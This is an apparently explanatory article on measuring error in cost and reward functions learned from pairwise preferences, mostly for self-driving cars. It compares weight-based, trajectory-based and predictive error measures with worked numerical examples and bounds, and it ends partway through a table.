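# Measuring error in cost and reward functions learned from preferences

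## Learning a cost function from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning infers what a person wants from a robot or another automated system. The system repeatedly shows the person two behaviours and asks which is better, then uses the answers to learn a formula that scores behaviours roughly as that person would. Researchers call the formula a reward function when high scores are good and a cost function when low scores are good. The formula is rarely exactly right, because the answers are few and some of them are mistakes. Users of the method therefore need to measure how far off it is, and the measures in use sometimes give conflicting results.

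A self-driving car is the usual example. Its planner, the software that decides how the car moves, commonly searches for the motion with the lowest cost over the next stretch of road, carries out the start of it, and then repeats the search. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) point out that the cost function critically influences the driving style, and that finding one passengers like remains a problem. One passenger may want to arrive early and not mind a truck close alongside, while another would gladly arrive two minutes later to keep clear of it.

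Passengers find it hard to state the numbers in a cost function, and Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, give that difficulty as one of the main reasons for learning from preferences. Few passengers could say how many seconds of delay they would accept for an extra metre of clearance. Scoring whole behaviours is not much easier. Stanford's ILIAD robotics laboratory, in *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), an account of the method for general readers, asks whether an onlooker could reliably score a robot's grasp of an object from 0 to 10, and how precise the score would be. A passenger could also take the wheel and demonstrate, but Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, observes that people can then show only how they drive, not how they want the car to drive. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences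 for Interactive Autonomy*, cites research by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people prefer a car that drives more timidly than they do.

A comparison requires less of the passenger, who only has to watch two drives and name the better one. According to Stanford ILIAD, psychologists concluded decades ago that people do this fairly reliably when there are few options.

### Features, weights and the planner

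A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions. For a car, the states record the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it, and the actions are steering and acceleration. A feature is a number that describes a trajectory. Sadigh used five in driving experiments: closeness to the edges of the road, departure from the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading relative to the road, and closeness to the other car. The road-edge feature, for example, shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance to the edge, so it is close to zero in the middle of the road and rises steeply near the side. Adding up a feature's values over all time steps gives one number for the whole trajectory.

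Weights are the parameters that say how much each feature counts. With n features φ₁ to φₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the cost of a trajectory ξ is

c(ξ, w) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ).

Suppose the car can make a trip in two ways, and two features matter: travel time in minutes, and a closeness score that rises whenever the car passes near another. Drive A takes 10 minutes and has a closeness score of 4. Drive B takes 12 minutes and has a closeness score of 1. For a passenger with weights (1, 1), A has a cost of 14 and B has a cost of 13, so B is better. For a passenger with weights (2, 1), who minds delay twice as much, the costs are 24 and 25, so A is better.

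A reward is the cost with its sign reversed, R(ξ) = −c(ξ, w), so the planner maximises it instead of minimising it. Sadigh and Bıyık use rewards and Wilde and colleagues use costs, but the choice makes no substantive difference.

Given a set of weights, the planner returns the trajectory with the lowest cost:

ξ*(w) = argmin c(ξ, w), taken over all trajectories ξ that the car can physically follow.

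The planner therefore maps weights to behaviour, and many different weights can produce the same behaviour. If A and B are the only drives available, the planner returns B whenever the weights make a unit of closeness count for more than two-thirds of a minute. A real planner searches a continuous range of trajectories, but Wilde and colleagues stress that different weights can still lead to similar or identical best paths.

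The weighted sum is a strong assumption. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that if a method learns only the weights, someone must still choose the features. If a passenger hates hard braking and no feature measures braking, no weights will capture that. A deep neural network could in principle learn its own features. But Bıyık notes that tracking uncertainty, as the method below does, becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, and mostly uses linear functions in experiments.

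### The noisy choice model

People do not always pick the option that their own weights favour. They may care about something outside the model, or the two options may be too alike to tell apart. The usual remedy is the noisy choice model, in which a person picks the better option with a probability that rises with the difference in reward:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

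If the two rewards are equal, the person picks each answer 50% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the person picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes such a person as noisily rational and cites support for the model from psychology and neuroscience. Some versions multiply the rewards by a rationality coefficient, β, which sets how consistently the person picks the answer with the higher reward. If β is 3, a reward difference of 1 is enough for the person to pick A about 95% of the time, and if β is 0, the person picks at random whatever the rewards are.

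Wilde and colleagues use a simpler but less realistic model, in which the person picks the better path with a fixed probability p, above one half, however similar the paths are. They tested their learning method on simulated users whose error rate did depend on similarity.

### What one answer reveals

Suppose the passenger picks B. If the answer is free of error, B costs no more than A, so 12w₁ + w₂ ≤ 10w₁ + 4w₂, which simplifies to w₂ ≥ ⅔w₁. Plotted with the two weights as axes, the boundary is a straight line through the origin, and the answer rules out all weights on one side of it. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. The boundary is always perpendicular to the difference between the two trajectories' feature values. Each further comparison adds another constraint, and Wilde and colleagues call the weights that satisfy all the constraints the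 feasible set.

Because every boundary passes through the origin, error-free comparisons can reveal the direction of the weights but not their length. Doubling both weights doubles both costs without changing their order, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) represent the same preferences. Researchers remove this redundancy by convention. Sadigh confines the weights to a ball of radius 1, and *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a more recent application, normalises them. Under the noisy choice model, however, the length affects choice probabilities. Doubling the weights doubles every reward difference, so an option chosen with 73% probability would be chosen with 88% probability. Once the length is fixed, the rationality coefficient has to account for this effect.

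A hard cut is risky when answers can be wrong, since a single slip may discard the true weights for good. A Bayesian update makes the cut soft. The system holds a belief, meaning a probability for every possible weight vector, and after each answer it multiplies that probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) × p(w).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The table shows the update for three candidate weight vectors when the passenger picks B. The vectors all have length 1 and are equally likely at the start.

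| Weights (time, closeness) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Chance of picking B | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 12 | 12% | 33% | 6% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 9.2 | 8.0 | 77% | 33% | 42% |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 1 | 95% | 33% | 52% |

The first candidate, (1, 0), which describes a passenger who cares only about time, is now unlikely but still possible. Suppose it is the true one and the passenger misjudged the drives. If the same comparison comes up twice more and the passenger picks A both times, the belief in (1, 0) rises to 68%. This calculation assumes that each answer depends only on the question and the weights, not on earlier answers. That may well be false if the passenger remembers the question.

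### The query loop

A query is one question to the user, usually asking them to compare two trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the best sequence of queries is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently. The system therefore chooses one query at a time.

In Sadigh's version, the loop begins with a uniform belief over the ball of possible weights. The system cannot list every vector in the ball, so it samples them with a random walk that visits vectors in proportion to their current probability. It uses the sample to construct a pair of trajectories whose comparison should be informative according to some selection rule. Both trajectories start from the same state, and the other vehicles act identically in both, so the passenger judges only the car's conduct. The passenger answers, the system updates the belief, and the next round begins with the updated belief.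 At the end, the system usually takes the average of the belief as its estimate of the weights and passes it to the planner.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of queries. Sadigh asked each participant in a user study for 10 answers, starting from a reference belief so that the answers only had to personalise it. Bıyık and colleagues instead assign each query a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop once no remaining query would yield more information than its cost.

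Comparisons can be inferred without asking explicit questions. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, the car assumes that the passenger prefers whichever episode of driving has the higher average emotion score. Passengers therefore don't have to recall complete trips, but misleading emotion readings become a second source of error. The paper's experiments do not test for this error because simulated passengers generated the emotion signal.

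### Where the method came from

The older approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations by someone who already performs the task well. It works poorly where good demonstrations are hard to get. For example, a person steering a robot arm cannot easily coordinate seven joints at once. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes an extreme case in swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly design a reward or demonstrate the target behaviour but can often still rank the robots' behaviours. Its learning system selects which behaviours to show the expert.

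The form of the method described above comes from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), and Sadigh's dissertation of the same year presents it at greater length. Earlier systems mostly picked their queries from a ready-made list. Sadigh and colleagues built each query as a pair of continuous motions that obey the physics of the car in a scene with other moving vehicles. Pairwise comparisons are still in use. *STAGE* (2026) learns driving style from pairwise comparisons of driving data and represents it as continuous values that go beyond a single scale of aggressiveness.

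### When is the result good enough, and which questions lead there?

After the first answer in the example, the belief was 42% for (0.6, 0.8) and 52% for (0, 1). These vectors are 37 degrees apart, which is a large difference in what the passenger might want. Yet B is the better drive under both, so the car makes the same choice between A and B either way. Now add a drive C that takes 10.5 minutes and has a closeness of 2. Under (0.6, 0.8), C costs 7.9 and B costs 8.0. Under (0, 1), C costs 2 and B costs 1. The best drive now depends on which vector is right, but one mistake is much worse than the other. Choosing B when (0.6, 0.8) is right raises the cost by only 0.1, while choosing C when (0, 1) is right doubles it.

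How good a learned cost function appears depends on whether one compares its weights with the true weights or its behaviour with the best behaviour. Neither comparison is necessarily reliable. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures in use, most of which fall into two classes, and found that both classes can fail to indicate how good the learned behaviour is. Outside simulations, there is also the problem that nobody knows the true weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the person's true utility.

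The choice of questions matters because each answer gives so little information. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls learning from preferences very inefficient, since it tries to recover a continuous function of many dimensions from binary answers. A question can also be informative in theory but impossible for the user to answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot that could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can see the difference. Theiner and colleagues warn of another problem in cars, where exploring many possible cost functions through badly chosen questions exposes the passenger to uncomfortable driving.

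The measure of error determines which questions are worth the passenger's time. A question that distinguishes the weights (0.6, 0.8) from (0, 1) is useful if the aim is to recover the weights, but not if A and B are the only drives the car can make.

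## The main error measures, defined and compared on one example

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's review (Conference on Robot Learning, 2022) uses "parameter-based" for measures that compare weights and "reward-based" for measures that compare behaviour. Plainer names for these are weight measures and trajectory measures. Predictive measures, a small third class, score how well the learned function predicts a person's choices. In the formulas, w_user is the vector of true weights, ŵ is the vector of learned weights, and ξ*(w) is, as before, the planner's trajectory under the weights w.

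### Weight measures

The most common weight measure is the alignment metric, the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weights:

alignment = (ŵ · w_user) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w_user‖).

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The metric is 1 when both vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when the learned weights reverse every preference. Dividing by the lengths leaves only direction, which is all that error-free comparisons can reveal. Computing the metric requires the true weights, so it suits simulations, where the researcher chooses them. Stanford ILIAD used it to compare ways of choosing questions and noted that a value close to 1 indicates convergence.

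An alignment value is hard to interpret without a baseline. The cosine changes slowly near 1, so an error of 10 degrees still gives .98 and an error of 20 degrees gives .94. If weights can be positive or negative and there are many features, two random vectors are nearly at right angles and have an alignment close to 0. Wilde and Alonso-Mora assume positive weights, which gives a ​random guess a much higher alignment, even with no answers from the user. For two long vectors with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the product of two entries averages ¼ and the square of one averages ⅓, so the alignment is about .75.

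Learning produces a belief over many weight vectors, and papers also differ in how they compute a single cosine from it. Stanford ILIAD averaged the vectors and took the cosine of the average. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, took the cosine for each vector and averaged the cosines, as did *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026). Suppose the belief is split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true weights point midway between them. The cosine of the average is 1, even though the belief is still divided between two very different vectors. The average of the cosines is .71, and it reaches 1 only when the whole belief is concentrated on the true direction.

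Wilde and colleagues, in their paper on maximum regret, rescale the alignment so that lower is better:

weight error = ½ (1 − alignment).

This measure is 0 when the two directions are the same, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite. It carries the same information as the alignment.

The mean squared weight error compares the vectors entry by entry:

MSE = (1/n) × [(ŵ₁ − w_user,₁)² + … + (ŵₙ − w_user,ₙ)²].

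The mean squared error starts at 0 and has no upper limit unless the weights are bounded. Unlike the alignment, it depends on the lengths of the weight vectors. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) represent the same preferences, yet their mean squared error is 1, so both vectors need to be normalised in the same way first. If both have length 1, the mean squared error equals 2(1 − alignment)/n, where n is the number of features, and the two measures rank any set of estimates in the same order. The division by n can make comparisons between problems with different numbers of features misleading. An alignment of .5 corresponds to a mean squared error of .5 with two features, but only .03 with 32.

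Both measures depend on the units of the features. In the earlier example, where time was in minutes, passengers with weights (1, 1) and (2, 1) preferred different drives. The alignment between their weights is .95. If the designer records time in seconds, the weights on time are divided by 60 and the alignment rises above .999, though the passengers still prefer different drives.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by computing the true and the learned reward at each point on a grid of feature vectors and reporting the correlation between the two. Strictly, this measure compares rewards and falls outside the 2022 classes. But on a full grid the features vary independently, so the correlation equals the alignment computed after multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation. Changing a feature's unit from minutes to seconds multiplies its standard deviation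 by 60 and divides its weight by 60, which leaves their product unchanged.

### Trajectory measures

A trajectory measure requires the true weights, a planner, and a particular task for the planner to solve, with its start, goal and obstacles. The researcher plans with the learned weights and then scores the resulting trajectory with the true ones. That score is the returned reward:

returned reward = R(ξ*(ŵ), w_user).

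It can be any number, and by itself it gives no indication of how much better the robot could have done. The other trajectory measures therefore compare it with the best achievable value:

absolute regret = R(ξ*(w_user), w_user) − R(ξ*(ŵ), w_user)

relative reward = R(ξ*(ŵ), w_user) / R(ξ*(w_user), w_user)

path error = c(ξ*(ŵ), w_user) / c*(w_user) − 1.

Here c*(w_user) is the lowest cost that any trajectory achieves under the true weights. Absolute regret is 0 at best, has no general upper limit, and is measured in units of reward. Path error, from the maximum-regret paper, is also 0 at best, and a value of 0.2 means the robot's trajectory has a cost 20% above the minimum. Relative reward lies between 0 and 1 as long as rewards are positive. When all rewards are negative, as when the reward is a cost with its sign reversed, a bad trajectory would score above 1, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora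 invert the fraction. If a task allows both positive and negative rewards, neither version works without some normalisation.

For costs, the inverted relative reward equals 1/(1 + path error). A trajectory that has twice the minimum cost has a path error of 1 and an inverted relative reward of 0.5.

The literature uses "regret" for at least three quantities. In the maximum-regret paper, it is the ratio of costs, which is 1 at best. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the difference in reward, which is 0 at best, as do Dennler and colleagues. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also list relative regret, which is 1 minus the relative reward. A regret of 1 is therefore a perfect result under the first definition, a loss of one unit of reward under the second, and the worst possible result under the third.

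The case for judging trajectories, according to Wilde and colleagues, is that users judge a robot by how close its behaviour comes to what they consider best and have no interest in the weights inside its motion planner. Many researchers now report both kinds of measure. Dennler and colleagues report alignment and absolute regret as complementary measures. They summarise each over a whole session by the area under its curve, divided by the number of interactions, so of two methods that end at the same value, the one that gets there sooner scores better. They also track a measure they call quality, the average true reward of the trajectories shown to the user in each question, which describes the teaching process more than the learned function.

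### One user, two estimates, two tasks

Wilde and Alonso-Mora compare the measures on a small navigation problem. The robot moves at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of circular arcs and straight lines, and the planner can choose the turning radius within limits. The two features are path length, which stands for time, and the integral of squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which stands for discomfort or risk. Both enter with a minus sign, so that the planner maximises a reward.

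The tasks in this example differ only in where the goal is. The user's true weights on length and jerk are (.5, .5). Estimate A, (.4, .6), gives jerk too much weight, and estimate B, (.6, .4), gives length too much. For A, the dot product ŵ · w_user is .4 × .5 + .6 × .5 = .5, and the vectors' norms are .721 and .707, which multiply to .510. The alignment is .5/.510 = .98, an angle of about 11 degrees. B is off by the same angle in the other direction, so its alignment is also .98.

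| Task | Weights | Returned reward | Relative reward | Absolute regret | Path error | Alignment | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True (.5, .5) | −5.84 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | A (.4, .6) | −5.92 | .98 | .08 | .01 | .98 | .01 |
| 1 | B (.6, .4) | −6.36 | .92 | .52 | .09 | .98 | .01 |
| 2 | True (.5, .5) | −3.39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A (.4, .6) | −3.56 | .95 | .17 | .05 | .98 | .01 |
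| 2 | B (.6, .4) | −3.39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | .98 | .01 |

The path errors follow from the returned rewards. The published table lists .1 for B's relative reward in the second task, but a regret of 0 implies a value of 1. It also lists .01 for the mean squared error of the true weights against themselves, which must be 0.

In the first task, B loses more than six times as much reward as A, a difference that neither weight measure reflects. In the second task, B's trajectory is as good as the best one, while A's falls short by .17. A researcher who chose between the estimates by their regret in the first task would therefore have picked the worse one for the second. A has the lower average regret over both tasks, .125 against .26, but with only two tasks, a third could easily change that result. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest using several test tasks, as is common in machine learning, and perhaps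 choosing them adversarially.

They trace the problem to how the best trajectory depends on the weights. Suppose the direct route to the goal passes an obstacle on its narrow side. Over a range of weights, the planner returns the same trajectory, the tightest feasible detour around the other side. Once the weight on length is high enough, the best trajectory switches sides and the collected reward jumps. A small error in the weights is harmless if the learned and true weights are on the same side of this switching point, but may lose a lot of reward if they are on opposite sides. The location of the switching points depends on the task.

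### Different weights, identical behaviour

Estimate B got the second task right with the wrong weights. Redundant features make this happen in every task. Suppose a car uses energy in proportion to travel time, and a designer includes both energy use and travel time as features, scaled so that their values are always equal. The true weights are (.9, .1) and the learned weights are (.1, .9). A drive on which both features equal x costs .9x + .1x = x under the true weights and .1x + .9x = x under the learned ones. Every drive has the same cost under both, so the planner behaves identically and the regret is always 0. But the alignment is .18/.82, or about .22, and the weight error is .39. More questions would not help, because no comparison of two drives could distinguish these weights.

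Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue more generally that a system should distinguish between rewards only where the difference matters for its purpose. Their reasons are that many parameter values can give the same reward, as with redundant features, and many different rewards can give the same behaviour, as with estimate B in the second task.

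That is sensible as long as the purpose stays the same. Suppose we use the learned weights in a different car, where time and energy use no longer rise and fall together. One drive has feature values (2, 2) and another has (5, 1). Under the true weights they cost 2 and 4.6, so the first is better. Under the learned weights they cost 2 and 1.4, so the planner picks the second, with a path error of 1.3. The low alignment, which looked like a false alarm in the old car, reflected a real fault in the weights that no drive in that car could reveal.

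### Where zero lies

Path error and relative reward are ratios, so they depend on where zero is set. Suppose the best drive costs 10 and the learned function's drive costs 12. The path error is 12/10 − 1 = .2. If the designer also counts a stretch of motorway that all the routes share, and this adds 90 to the cost of every drive, the costs become 100 and 102 and the path error falls to .02. Subtracting 9.9 from the original costs instead gives .1 and 2.1, and a path error of 20. The absolute regret is 2 in all three cases.

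The passenger's answers cannot be used to determine the right zero point for the rewards, because a constant added to both rewards cancels out under the noisy choice model. A percentage loss is therefore meaningful only if zero cost is meaningful, as it is for travel time or distance, and it means little for a sum of arbitrary penalty scores.

The constant must also be the same for every trajectory. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how models learn people's travel choices, notes that constant shifts are harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose one drive takes 10 time steps and costs 10, and another takes 15 steps and costs 8. Adding 1 to the cost of each step raises the totals to 20 and 23, so the second drive goes from better to worse. The shift changes the preferences themselves, not just how one measures the error.

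Absolute regret has the opposite weakness. Adding a constant does not change it, but doubling the true weights doubles it, even though the preferences stay the same. If simulated users have weight vectors of different lengths, the longest vectors dominate the average regret, whereas ratios are unaffected. Researchers who report absolute regret should therefore give all the true weight vectors the same length.

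A third option is to divide by the range of rewards. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm that carries objects across a cluttered surface. They use the learned weights to pick the top 20 trajectories from a test set, and report the average true reward of these, normalised by the range of true rewards in the set. The scale runs from the worst trajectory to the best, so shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't change the score. If costs range from 10 to 30, a trajectory that costs 12 scores (30 − 12)/(30 − 10) = .9, and adding 90 to every cost leaves that unchanged. But the score depends on how bad the worst trajectory is, so a test set full of absurd trajectories can make any method look good. If the worst cost were 110 instead of 30, the same trajectory would score .98.

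### Predictive measures

Predictive measures do not require the true weights. The researcher sets some of a person's answers aside during learning and checks how well the learned function predicts them. Choice accuracy is the share of these answers that it predicts correctly, from 0 to 1, and guessing gives about .5 when each question has two options. Log-likelihood also takes the confidence of the predictions into account. In the 2021 paper on scale feedback, Wilde and colleagues compute it as

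log-likelihood = log E[P(D_val | w)],

where D_val is the set of answers held back and E is the average over the belief that the system has formed from the other answers. The value is 0 at best and has no lower limit. With natural logarithms, a 50% guess contributes −.69 per question. A correct prediction made with 90% confidence contributes −.11, and a wrong one made with the same confidence contributes −2.30.

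Drives A, B and C from the earlier example show how predictive measures can disagree with measures of behaviour. The drives take 10, 12 and 10.5 minutes and have closeness scores of 4, 1 and 2. For a passenger with weights (1, 1), their costs are 14, 13 and 12.5, so C is the best. Suppose the passenger compares every pair and answers without error. The table shows the scores of two estimates on these three answers, using probabilities from the noisy choice model.

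| Estimate | Costs of A, B, C | Drive chosen | Absolute regret | Alignment | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 24, 25, 23 | C | 0 | .95 | 2 of 3 | −1.75 |
| (1, 2) | 18, 14, 14.5 | B | .5 | .95 | 2 of 3 | −1.02 |

Each estimate gets one pair wrong. The weights (2, 1) rank A and B in the wrong order, but the car would choose neither with C available, so the mistake doesn't affect the passenger. The weights (1, 2) rank the two best drives in the wrong order, so the car takes the second-best. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally. Log-likelihood is higher for (1, 2), even though it leads to the worse drive, because it gives the wrong answer a probability only slightly above one half and the right answers on the other two pairs probabilities close to 1. The true weights have a log-likelihood of −.99, only slightly higher than that of (1, 2).

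Log-likelihood is also the only one of these scores that changes when the learned weights are scaled up, because larger weights make every prediction more confident. In the scale-feedback study, users placed a slider between two options. The paper notes that log-likelihood rises when the model assumes very noisy users, because almost any slider position is then fairly probable and inaccurate predictions carry little penalty. It describes the measure as better suited to comparing methods than to judging a single result.

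Some researchers prefer a predictive measure even in simulations. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) reports log-likelihood alongside alignment, on the grounds that the reward or regret of an optimised behaviour does not suit a study concerned only with learning the reward. This argument has some merit, since a poor planner can produce bad behaviour from a good reward function. But a predictive score depends on the questions used for testing. Ellis and colleagues, who use a two-way version of log-likelihood to compare reward functions, recommend that these questions represent the environment in which the robot will work. With real people, predictive measures are often the only class of the three available.

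### What each measure leaves out

Weight measures do not depend on the task, and researchers disagree about whether this is a fault or a merit. The maximum-regret paper counts it as a fault, because the weight error is the same for every training and test task and so cannot show how well the learned preferences carry over. The scale-feedback paper lists it as an advantage of alignment, which is global and needs no separate test value. Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate both sides with a robot that learns to carry dishes around a kitchen. A trajectory measure describes how well the robot does in that kitchen but gives no direct information about how it would do in another. Exactly correct weights would work in any kitchen with the same features, but nearly correct weights might not.

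| Measure | Range | Needed to compute it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | −1 to 1 | True weights | The planner, the task instance and the size of the loss |
| Weight error | 0 to 1 | True weights | The planner, the task instance and the size of the loss |
| Mean squared weight error | 0 upwards | True weights, normalised like the learned ones | The planner, the task instance and the size of the loss |
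| Returned reward | Any number | True weights, planner, task | Other task instances, and the best achievable reward |
| Absolute regret | 0 upwards | True weights of a fixed length, planner, task | Other task instances |
| Relative reward | 0 to 1 | True weights, planner, task, a meaningful zero | Other task instances, and the size of the loss in absolute terms |
| Path error | 0 upwards | True weights, planner, task, a meaningful zero | Other task instances, and the size of the loss in absolute terms |
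| Log-likelihood | No lower limit, up to 0 | Held-back answers, choice model | The planner, the size of the loss, and tasks unlike the test questions |
| Choice accuracy | 0 to 1 | Held-back answers | The planner, the size of the loss, tasks unlike the test questions, and the confidence of each prediction |

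## What can be proved about weight error and trajectory error

In the navigation example, the robot lost at most .52 units of reward when the alignment was .98. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove in their first theorem that no such limit holds in general. If the alignment between the true and learned weights is even slightly below 1, then for any amount of reward, there is a task in which planning with the learned weights loses more than that amount. The same proof covers the mean squared weight error.

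Learned weights can align closely with a passenger's true weights and still lead to a large loss. Suppose the true weights on time and closeness are (1, 1) and the learned weights are (1, 1.1), which gives an alignment of .999. Drive D takes 10 minutes and has a closeness score of 20, while drive E takes 31 minutes and has a closeness score of 0. Under the true weights, D costs 30 and E costs 31, so D is better. Under the learned weights, D costs 32 and E still costs 31, so the planner picks E and the passenger loses 1. If every feature value were 100 times as large, the planner would still pick E, and the loss would be 100. A similar pair of drives exists for any two weight vectors that point in different directions, because some difference in features always raises the cost under one and lowers it under the other.

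The path error in this example is about 3% at every scale, since the costs grow along with the loss. For these weights it cannot exceed 10% in any task, as long as no feature takes negative values. The two vectors give time the same weight, and the learned one gives closeness 10% more, so the learned cost of any drive lies between its true cost and 1.1 times its true cost. The true cost of the planner's drive is therefore at most its learned cost. Because the planner minimises learned cost, the learned cost of its drive is at most that of the passenger's best drive, which is at most 1.1 times the best drive's true cost.

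This protection disappears if the learned weights miss a feature altogether, which illustrates the second theorem: however high the relative reward is in a training task, it can be arbitrarily close to 0 in test tasks. Suppose the learned weights are (1, 0) and the training task is an empty road, where every drive has a closeness score of 0. The planner picks the quickest drive, which is also the passenger's favourite, so the relative reward is 1. Because closeness doesn't vary in this task, the result is no evidence that its weight is right. In the test task the road is busy. One drive takes 10 minutes with a closeness score of 1,000, and another takes 11 minutes with a score of 0. The planner picks the first, at a true cost of 1,010 instead of 11. The relative reward, inverted because these are costs, is about .01, and heavier traffic can push it as close to 0 as one likes.

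### A bound when the features have limits

The first theorem depends on tasks with ever larger features. If the features have limits, a small weight error does guarantee a small loss, and the proof takes two lines. Let φ_user be the feature values of the passenger's best drive and φ̂ those of the drive that the planner picks under the learned weights ŵ. The regret is the difference between their true costs:

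regret = w_user · (φ̂ − φ_user).

The planner picked its drive because no other costs less under ŵ, so ŵ · (φ̂ − φ_user) is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the right-hand side can only make that side larger:

regret ≤ (w_user − ŵ) · (φ̂ − φ_user) ≤ ‖w_user − ŵ‖ × ‖φ̂ − φ_user‖.

The regret is therefore at most the distance between the weights times the distance between the features. For drives D and E, the weights differ by .1 and the feature values by (21, −20), a vector of length 29, so the bound is 2.9. The actual regret is 1. Making the features 100 times as large raises the bound to 290 and the regret to 100, so the result is consistent with the first theorem.

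When both weight vectors have length 1 and the angle θ between the true and learned weights is at most 90 degrees, the largest possible regret is exactly G × sin θ, where G is the largest distance between the feature vectors of any two trajectories the robot could take. This happens when two drives tie under the learned weights, the planner picks the worse one, and the drives differ as much as they can in the direction that matters to the passenger. Raising the alignment from .98 to .999 reduces the largest possible regret from .20G to .04G.

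*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) proves a similar result for decision rules, such as a rule for choosing which patient receives a kidney. The features lie between 0 and 1, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Weight error is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and true weights, which is at most 2. If this error is at most ε, the learned rule has a regret of at most 2ε. Any rule's score under the learned weights differs from its true score by at most ε, so the selected rule's score may be up to ε too high and the best rule's score up to ε too low.

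The derivation above improves this to ε because it uses the difference between the two rules instead of scoring each separately. Features between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so the product of the weight gap and the feature gap is at most ε. An example shows that no smaller bound is possible. If the true weights are (.6, .4) and the learned weights are (.5, .5), the L1 error is .2. Two options with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie under the learned weights, and picking the worse one loses exactly .2.

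### How far the average is from the worst case

Flanigan and Si also measured how much of this possible loss occurs in simulation. Each decision was a choice among five candidates with five random features. A learner that selected its questions by information gain estimated the weights of 40 simulated people. The learner assumed the noisy choice model, but the simulated people departed from it whenever they were torn between two candidates or indifferent to them. In those cases they flipped a coin in one condition, chose by their most important decisive feature in another, and favoured the candidate most like themselves in a third.

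The L1 errors were 14% to 24% of the maximum, or roughly .28 to .48. The table shows the resulting regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates.

| Behaviour when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Most similar candidate | 2.6% | 39% |

To find the worst case, Flanigan and Si took all feature differences between −1 and 1 that the learned weights score at zero or below, and searched for the one with the highest true value. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it exactly. Widening the limits to ±100 would multiply the worst-case value by 100, as the first theorem requires.

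The worst-case losses are not far below the bound of ε, while the average losses are a small fraction of it. Average regret also closely followed the alignment in these simulations, but the setting favours that result because the candidates' features were independent and evenly spread. A car's planner offers only physically possible trajectories, whose features may be correlated.

Some of the weight error came from forcing undecided people to choose. In a second set of simulations, people could say they were undecided, and the learner used these answers as information about the weights. With moderate levels of indecision, its L1 error fell below .05 after about 25 questions and reached .014 after 100. After 100 questions, a learner that received only forced choices, with exactly the kind of noise it assumed, still had an error of .16, and one that discarded the undecided answers had an error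 of .34. The error may be larger with real people, since Flanigan and Si assume that people report indecision accurately apart from some noise. They concede that people might overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding.

All these bounds also assume that the person's preferences are a weighted sum of the listed features. One of the paper's examples breaks this assumption. A rule must allocate two items between two people, one of whom is a relative of the person answering the questions. The respondent mainly wants an equal split and slightly favours the relative. Whether giving one item to the relative makes the split more equal depends on who gets the other item, so answers to questions about single items don't show the wish for equality. The learner recovers only the slight preference and gives the relative both items. Its model fits every answer, yet the more the respondent cares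 about equality, the closer the chosen rule's regret comes to that of the worst possible rule.

### Why regret moves in steps

The bound changes smoothly with the weights, but the regret often does not. In the earlier example, drives A, B and C take 10, 12 and 10.5 minutes and have closeness scores of 4, 1 and 2. The weight on closeness is s and the weight on time is 1 − s. The passenger weights both equally, so the true value of s is .5 and C is the best drive.

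| Learned value of s | Planner's drive | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Below .2 | A | .75 |
| Between .2 and .6 | C | 0 |
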